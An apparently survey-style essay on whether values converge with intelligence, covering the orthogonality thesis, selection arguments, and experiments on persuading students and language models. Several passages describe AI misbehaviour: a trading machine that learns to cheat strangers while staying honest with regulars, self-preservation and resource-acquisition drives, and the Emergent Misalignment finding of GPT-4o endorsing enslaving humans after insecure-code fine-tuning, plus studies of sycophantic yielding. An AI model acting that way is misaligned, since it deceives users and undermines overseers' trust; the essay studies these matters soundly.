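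What a system learns depends partly on what counts as success for it. Suppose a trading machine earns 2 from each honest deal, or 5 by cheating a partner, who then never deals with it again. Let d be the probability that an honest deal leads to another. Honesty earns an average of 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d), which is more than 5 when d is above 0.6. A machine that learns from its earnings will therefore become very good at detecting trust and recognizing when it can safely betray it. It will be honest with regular customers and cheat people who are passing through.

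An agent can therefore meet one half of Railton's definition without meeting the other. Caligula could detect suffering as reliably as any nurse and respond by prolonging it. According to *Do we have agents already?*, a set of Stanford course notes, Railton lists questions a person might ask about an act, such as how it would feel to do it and whether they could face what others would think. A machine could answer both questions correctly and have no feelings about the answers.

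Still, a mind that developed among partners it needed might come to keep its promises without calculating, as most people do, and could continue to do so after it stopped needing them. It might then value honesty for its own sake, and we would have little reason to deny that this was a moral value. This would support a convergence claim restricted to minds that learn among others and depend on them, much like the one that follows from Velleman's view.

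### Values that bend with intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states a strong form of the thesis, that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. At the other extreme is the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases, which Jessica Taylor calls the diagonality thesis. Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects both. She thinks that greater intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, so the relation between intelligence and values is oblique rather than orthogonal or diagonal.

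One of her arguments starts from coherence. Maximising expected utility takes more computation than a simple mind can manage, but a very intelligent mind has some reason to come close to it, because it is otherwise vulnerable to money pumps. So preferences probably change as intelligence increases, but the change is in their form, and a kind agent and a cruel one can both become more coherent without becoming more alike.

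Another argument is that we cannot always tell beliefs and values apart. For the eager traveller at the bridge, a safe crossing (0.7 × 10) and a fall (0.3 × −10) added 7 and −3 to the expected value of crossing. A second traveller who gives the bridge an even chance of holding, but values crossing safely at 14 and falling at −6, gets the same 7 and −3, and so also crosses. If both use Bayes's rule, they will keep making the same choice when the engineer brings new evidence. Taylor infers that if thinking changes an agent's beliefs, including its priors, we should doubt that it leaves the agent's values unchanged. She considers this argument weaker than the one from coherence, and it does seem weak, because being able to describe the same behaviour in two ways doesn't imply that a cleverer agent would behave differently.

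Taylor also relies on ontological crises. She doubts that an agent's old goals can be satisfactorily translated into its new model of the world, and thinks that caring about paperclips is most natural for minds of roughly human intelligence and increasingly artificial for minds far above it. This would make some goals harder to keep than others, which is enough to cast doubt on the strong thesis.

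Her argument from symmetry comes closest to morality. She says that people who think more tend to notice that things they had treated differently are alike, and adjust their values to fit. Someone who minds a friend's pain may realise that a stranger's pain is no different and begin to mind that too. But this kind of thinking extends whatever values a mind already has. Bostrom's sand counter, which cares only about the grains on Boracay, might notice that the grains on the next island differ only in location and start counting those too.

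Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees from parallel, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One commenter preferred 60 degrees. If her guess were right in some meaningful sense, the convergence claim would be nearly true, but nobody has proposed a way to measure the angle. She also says her view doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good.

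### Whether competition favours some goals

The philosopher Nick Land, whose writing inspired much of Taylor's essay, goes further. He imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might radically change what he wants. Land calls the desire to take such a pill the "will to think". A paperclip maker that wanted to preserve its goal would refuse the pill. Land objects to treating values as separate from intelligence. In a passage that *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, he points out that even defenders of the orthogonality thesis admit that advanced intelligence brings some values with it. He means what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls "basic AI drives", such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

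Bostrom treats these drives as useful means to almost any final goal, while Land thinks they become ends. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer known as lumpenspace, defends a version of Land's idea. Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible, that a machine can understand human morality without caring about it, and that no argument persuades every mind. But the essay argues that among machines that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open would tend to outlast those with narrow goals.

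Part of the supposed advantage of valuing intelligence for its own sake is that a narrow goal takes work to maintain. A paperclip maker must work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its theory of physics changes, while a rival that values intelligence for its own sake can skip this. Suppose the rival doubles its resources in each round of growth, and the paperclip maker uses 1 per cent of its resources for this work and so grows by a factor of 1.98. After 100 rounds the rival is about 2.7 times as large. That advantage is real, but growth has limits. A rival that began as a single atom would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 266 doublings, and would then be only about 14 times as large as the paperclip maker. The gap could keep widening only if the two went on competing for the resources they already held.

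A paperclip maker could also avoid wasting resources by making no paperclips until it had won. Lumpenspace grants that a machine can pursue knowledge and resources purely as means, but doubts that a narrow final goal would survive long reflection and repeated changes of theory. The argument needs evidence on this point. Lumpenspace lists findings that would count against it, such as capable models that kept the exact targets of their training through major changes in how they understood the world, or machines with narrow goals that regularly beat those that pursued intelligence.

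The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that a machine with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might need to defeat all its rivals only once, after which competition would no longer threaten its goal. Lumpenspace replies that the machine would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for unforeseen dangers, all of which takes intelligence. But needing to stay intelligent doesn't give the machine a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

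Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without being very clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying machines might defeat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants don't compete with us for control of the world, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Another commenter observed that thinking uses energy, so competition also works against minds that are cleverer than they need to be. Intelligence can make up for the energy it uses by finding new sources, as human intelligence has, but once there are no more to find, something like a swarm of locusts might have the advantage.

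Even if the essay is right about which minds win, the winners might not share much. One reader noted that a mind can become more intelligent in endlessly many ways, for example by exploring different branches of mathematics. Two machines that each want the available computers for themselves are like Sobel's two people who each want the larger slice of cake. They may fight because they want the same kind of thing. The argument also doesn't show that a shared goal would be moral, and lumpenspace doesn't claim that it would be.

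### Values from one history

Heylighen draws nearly the opposite lesson from natural selection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026). He traces values to the fact that living things die unless they constantly maintain themselves. Animals have evolved inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. He calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Competition for food and mates also gave many animals a drive to dominate others.

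Language models, the AI systems that learn to continue human text, have a different history. Heylighen argues that people select them for being useful, so we have no reason to expect them to want power or survival for their own sake. They have picked up preferences from the people whose writing they learned from. If a model completes "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong", it does so because human authors would.

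Lumpenspace and Heylighen agree that selection shapes values, and disagree mainly about what does the selecting. Heylighen's account would explain why humans and language models often make similar moral judgements, but it would also make their agreement weak evidence for the convergence claim, because the models learned our values from human writing rather than reaching them independently. A mind that learned from the writings of Caligulas would pick up Caligulas' values by the same process.

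Heylighen also argues that intelligence cannot work without a rich set of values. A chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, too many for any computer to examine. A mind in the real world faces far more possibilities and needs values to pick out the few that are relevant. He concludes that a machine devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, so the orthogonality thesis fails for real minds.

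He is surely right that a mind needs some way of ignoring most possibilities, but this doesn't rule out a mind with a strange final goal. Chess programs learn or follow rough guides to which positions are promising, and they use those guides only to win. A sand counter could likewise learn to attend to tides and ignore poetry.

### Agreeing on the good and wanting it

None of these processes leads reliably to morality. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether most people with power would eventually discover what is good and act on it. Forethought thinks a global dictator would be unlikely to do so even under good conditions, though it found that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought one probably would.

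Its argument depends on what motivates well-meaning people. Alice may want to help the poor and also believe that helping them is best. If she learned that something else was best, she might keep helping the poor anyway, or she might switch because she had wanted all along to do whatever is best. Philosophers say that in the second case she wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants it under the description "good". Only people who want the good in this way are motivated to follow moral discoveries wherever they lead, and Forethought doubts that most people are like this.

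Forethought argues that present agreement is weak evidence that people's values would converge. People with very different values all favour health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology they could pursue what they ultimately care about, and they might then want very different things. Someone who valued only pleasure might want to fill the universe with a featureless bliss that would seem nearly worthless to someone who valued satisfied preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could move their views much further apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

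Moral progress is also weak evidence that capable minds would come to share values. Many societies have moved towards liberal values, but we judge that change by the values we gained from it. Groups that suffered discrimination often won better treatment by demanding it, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day cannot do.

Forethought then argues that agreement on the good and motivation to promote it are hard to get together, whatever the truth about morality:

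- If moral realism is true, people may well come to agree, but on something that strikes them as strange or even alien. If judging an act to be right always brings some motivation, they may choose not to find out what is right. If it doesn't, they may find out and not care.
- If moral realism is false, morality is closer to what people already want, but they have much less reason to agree. Even two utilitarians who both wanted as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of mind should have them.

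The argument that moral realism would not help depends on the true morality being far from what people want, which Forethought presents as likely but cannot show. Forethought also asks for very close agreement on the correct moral view, because it believes that small moral differences could remove most of the value of the future. The convergence claim requires only that minds come to have similar final goals, whether or not those goals are correct, so it could be true even if Forethought is right.

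Forethought itself discusses the strongest answer to its argument. Much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, which superintelligent advisers could correct. And people may not need to care much about doing good if they are rich enough. Suppose a woman values spending c on herself at ln(c), the natural logarithm of c, so that each extra unit matters less to her. She values each unit she spends on doing good at only 0.001. Once c reaches 1,000, another unit spent on herself is also worth just 0.001 to her, so she keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away the rest. If she has a million, she gives away 999,000.

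Forethought accepts the reasoning but doubts that it will favour morality, because some selfish desires never fade either. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of those earnings. The calculation also assumes that the woman already cares a little about doing good. If the 0.001 were 0, as it would be for the sand counter, no amount of wealth would make her give anything away.

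Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people wanted a pleasant and fairly ordinary future, they might take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to a utilitarian minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted without changing their final goals, so such a bargain would not support the convergence claim. The bargain would also be open to blackmail. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless those who did care handed over their share.

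## Whether argument changes values: experiments on people and language models, 2020 to 2026

Most claims about how reflection would change people's goals rest on history or imagination. Since 2020 a few researchers have tested whether moral arguments change what people do, and others have tried to change the moral views of language models.

Experiments on people and language models can show whether values change along with ability among the minds we have, and whether arguments or something else cause the change. A person may yield to social pressure rather than to a reason. A person may also act differently without valuing anything new, as the reluctant traveller did in crossing the bridge after hearing the engineer's evidence. But experiments can't settle a claim about every possible mind. Even if an argument persuaded everyone in a study, some other mind might reject it, and if one person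 rejected it, a better argument might have worked. The minds available for study are also much alike, since people share a brain design and language models learn from what people write.

### Students and meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) describe what they believe is the first controlled study of whether ordinary university ethics teaching changes behaviour outside the classroom. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because he had earlier found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but said they ate it about as often. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy substantially less meat.

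The researchers divided the students in four large introductory classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups, and 1,143 students attended their group's lesson. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an eleven-minute film about factory farming. The other group had a similar lesson about giving to charity. The researchers collected 13,642 food receipts from 495 students who had paid with their student cards.

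Before the lesson, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The drop seems to have lasted at least several weeks. The researchers found only one student who appeared to have become a vegetarian after the class. Most of the change came from many students buying a little less meat.

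Opinions changed too. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But students' opinions were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect one). Both measures were imprecise, which would weaken any correlation, but the figure still raises doubts about whether students bought less meat because the argument had convinced them.

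Other parts of the lesson could have influenced the students. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. In the questionnaire, a third of the students who had studied meat said they had watched the whole film, which has upsetting scenes, and another quarter said they had started it. The researchers also gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In both groups, only about 10 per cent of the students who used it chose a vegetarian meal, so the lesson made no visible difference there. The lesson about charity may have backfired, because students who had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid it than students who had not.

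### The argument and the film

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to separate the effect of the argument from that of the film. All 730 students in the study read and discussed Rachels's article, but only about half the discussion groups watched the film first. This time the teaching assistants had varied diets. The researchers compared the 730 students' purchases with those of 226 students who took none of the courses.

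The table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat. The researchers used this cut-off to leave out small snacks and drinks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: lesson on meat, film optional | 52% | 45% |
| 2020: lesson on charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2021: lesson on meat with the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2021: lesson on meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2021: no lesson | 52% | 53% |

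The argument changed opinions about as much without the film as with it. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 56 per cent in the groups that did not see the film, and from 35 to 51 per cent in those that did. Purchases seem to have changed more in the groups that saw it. Hume might have expected this, since he thought that beliefs do not move people unless something stirs their feelings.

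But the evidence for such a difference is weak. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students, which gave them roughly an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2020. The drop from 50 to 47 per cent could easily be chance. When they counted every purchase, including cheap ones, the figure for the groups without the film fell from 30 to 25 per cent, which was barely statistically significant. So the argument and discussion may have had some effect even without the film.

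The people around them also influenced students. At the end of each session, students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Where the teaching assistant had said they were vegetarian, 31 per cent pledged, compared with 20 per cent where the assistant had said they ate meat. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. But opinions also shifted among students whose assistants said they ate meat, so students were not simply copying their teachers.

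The effects of such lessons may fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others of 215 students at Occidental College, some of whom heard how eating meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of those students' purchases, then slowly returned to nearly its old level by the end of the year.

Even a lasting change in diet would not show that argument had changed a final goal. Rachels asks readers to agree that suffering needs a good enough justification, and most of the students presumably thought so already. A student who cared about suffering, learned how much of it is caused by producing a cheeseburger, and ordered something else would have found a better means to a goal they already had. To test the ends claim for someone like Caligula, researchers would need a listener who did not already care about suffering.

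### Whether capable models come to want the same things

If Railton is right that a mind can learn to respond to moral concerns much as it learns other things, we might expect more capable language models to have better values, or at least more similar ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more similar values. They took pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked models of very different abilities which outcome they preferred. They then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices.

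More capable models were more coherent. A utility function fitted their choices better, and the largest models showed circular preferences like those of Gustafsson's academic less than 1 per cent of the time. The utility functions of capable models were also more alike than those of weaker models.

The researchers attribute this similarity to the models having learned from largely the same text, so it may not support the convergence claim. Heylighen's account of where models get their preferences would predict the same result. A better test would check whether the preferences of capable models converge even when the models have learned from very different material. The experiment also forced a choice between every pair of options, so it could not record a lack of preference, such as the owner of the Fabergé egg might have. And the preferences the models shared were not always admirable. GPT-4o's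 choices implied that a life in some countries was worth several times as much as a life in others, and few moral realists would accept that as a moral truth.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed a model's behaviour without giving it any argument. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not warn the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The original model almost never did.

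The flawed code alone did not produce this effect. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same training did not change the model's other answers. The apparent deceit seems to have made the difference. So a model's moral conduct in different areas can be linked, since training it to deceive in one narrow task also changes how it talks about murder or politics. But the change was for the worse and required no increase in ability. It is also unclear whether the model had acquired a new goal, because it still answered most of the questions normally and may have learned to play a villain some of the time.

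### Yielding to reasons and yielding to company

Unlike further training, an ordinary conversation leaves the model itself unchanged and changes only the text it is given. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied how that text affects the moral judgements of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 78 dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. For most of the models, the researchers could see the probability of every possible answer, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer itself.

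In one experiment, researchers reminded models of their answers and then gave them arguments for different ones. When the new answer was one or two points away, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not adopt the distant answer in any of 157 trials. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how persuasive another model had judged each argument, so weak arguments don't seem to explain it.

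The percentages may overstate the resistance. Forty per cent of a 2-point gap and 16 per cent of a 5-point gap are both 0.8 of a point. Perhaps an argument tends to move a model by about the same amount whatever position it supports, which would be enough to bring the model to a nearby answer but not a distant one. The researchers also did not compare good and bad arguments for the same position, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quality of an argument matters.

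Wang and Koch first tested models without giving them any arguments. They told each model that someone had earlier given an answer the model did not favour, and varied who had supposedly given it. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer to its real one in 91 per cent of trials when the text attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user, and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. Much of the effect depended on the word "your". Newer models accepted an answer falsely attributed to them in only 12 to 42 per cent of trials. When a model had accepted such an answer, the researchers argued for its original view. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted answer in 26 to 47 per cent of these cases, and the small model Qwen-2.5 did so in 86 per cent.

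Wang and Koch say that neither holding a view oneself nor the number of others who hold it is evidence for it. This is slightly too strong, because someone who remembers thinking hard about a question has some reason to trust their answer. But the memory in this case was false, and it would be odd for a single pronoun to make that much difference.

They also put each of seven models in a group with three copies of itself, which were instructed to argue for assigned positions. The two least capable models lost confidence steadily as opponents replaced supporters. The other five kept their confidence when two copies opposed them and one supported them, and three of the five were most confident in that situation. When all three copies opposed them, the more capable models ended up giving their original answer a probability below one half in 41.5 per cent of trials, and the less capable ones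 did so in 91.5 per cent.

This suggests that more capable models are less inclined to follow a crowd, but each extra opponent added an argument as well as a vote, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The more capable models were also mostly newer, and their makers may have trained them to resist pressure, in which case their independence would not be due to intelligence alone.

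### Ten rounds of persuasion

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested longer conversations, in which one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds. The conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would carry out and another would refuse. The persuading model used a single technique throughout, such as giving information, describing what most people think, or citing prominent people. The table shows how often the other model changed its stated view.

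| | Information | Social norms | Prominent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.9% | 24.4% |

If a model were persuaded only by reasons, it should respond much more to information than to appeals to popularity or fame. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to this pattern, while GPT-OSS-120B responded almost equally to all three techniques and DeepSeek-V3.1 responded slightly less to information. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the larger differences are between models. GPT-5 was by far the most persuadable of the four, so more capable models are not always harder to persuade.

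Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by political writers and historical figures. Models that researched on the web changed less, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers.

The researchers also checked whether the models' actions changed, by giving them tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a moral or political position. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated views and 40.6 per cent of its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often (40.0 per cent) than its stated views (24.9 per cent). Stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

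Neither kind of change shows that a model acquired a new final goal, because a new conversation without the earlier text would start from the old answers. A person who forgot every discussion overnight could still change their mind during the day, but we would hesitate to say that their deepest values had changed each time.

### From a changed opinion to later behaviour

A real change in values should affect what an agent does after the conversation has moved on. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on tasks unrelated to the persuasion. For example, a model might first be given an argument against climate engineering and then be asked to research ways to quit smoking. Other runs began with a neutral conversation of the same length or none.

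| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time taken | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Web research: different sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Programming: time spent coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that web research took 56 per cent longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. But on all three measures, the runs with persuasion were closer to those with no conversation. The neutral conversation seems to have had the more unusual effect, and it is hard to guess why. Individual runs also varied greatly.

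More importantly, web research increased by a similar amount whether or not the model had changed its opinion. Models that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in later behaviour either. So whatever altered the later work, it probably wasn't the new opinion. (In a separate test, telling a model directly that it believed a claim led to about 3.2 searches per task, compared with 4.4 when the researchers told it that it disbelieved the claim. An assigned opinion can therefore have some effect.)

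Jeong and colleagues also found that opinions often changed when the researchers used no persuasive technique. GPT-4.1 nano, the small model behind most of their results, lastingly changed its opinion in 52 per cent of these trials. Persuasive techniques raised this to between 63 and 69 per cent. Llama 3.1 changed its opinion in 87 per cent of trials without them and less often with them. These models seem to have had few settled opinions for an argument to overturn. The results may not carry over to stronger models, but they show why an experiment on persuasion needs control trials without persuasion.

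### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect values to improve with intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants. In several of the studies, participants read about a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that the character was very intelligent, some that it was not, and some that a breakthrough had suddenly made it far more intelligent. They then rated how moral they expected the character to be.

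Participants expected the more intelligent character to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. They might have meant only that the character would understand morality better, which a clever amoralist could also do. So in three studies Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing which acts people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were, which is nearly Bostrom's definition of intelligence in the orthogonality thesis.

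Participants still expected greater intelligence to bring better motives. They expected competence to improve more than motives, which is reasonable, but in one study a breakthrough in intelligence also raised OmegaAI's expected moral motivation, by about twice as much as Tom's. When Myers and Everett asked directly how the breakthrough would change the character, participants predicted similar gains in motivation for both. They also expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because a powerful machine can do more damage even if it means well.

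The participants' answers are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and they were guessing what one machine would probably be like. There is some evidence for their guess, since more capable models on the market tend to agree better with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett argue that this correlation results largely from deliberate and expensive training. For example, companies have people compare a model's answers and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Someone who infers good motives from intelligence alone may therefore be right about today's products for the wrong reason, and would be wrong about an equally capable model without that training.

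Participants may have assumed that responsible engineers would build OmegaAI to be good. Myers and Everett think this explanation fits poorly with the studies that changed only OmegaAI's intelligence, but they can't rule it out. Their participants were mainly British, and they rated imaginary characters, so they might judge a real machine differently after dealing with it. Betley's experiment supports the point about training, which doesn't depend on what participants think. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of deceitful code undid some of its good conduct without first making it less intelligent.
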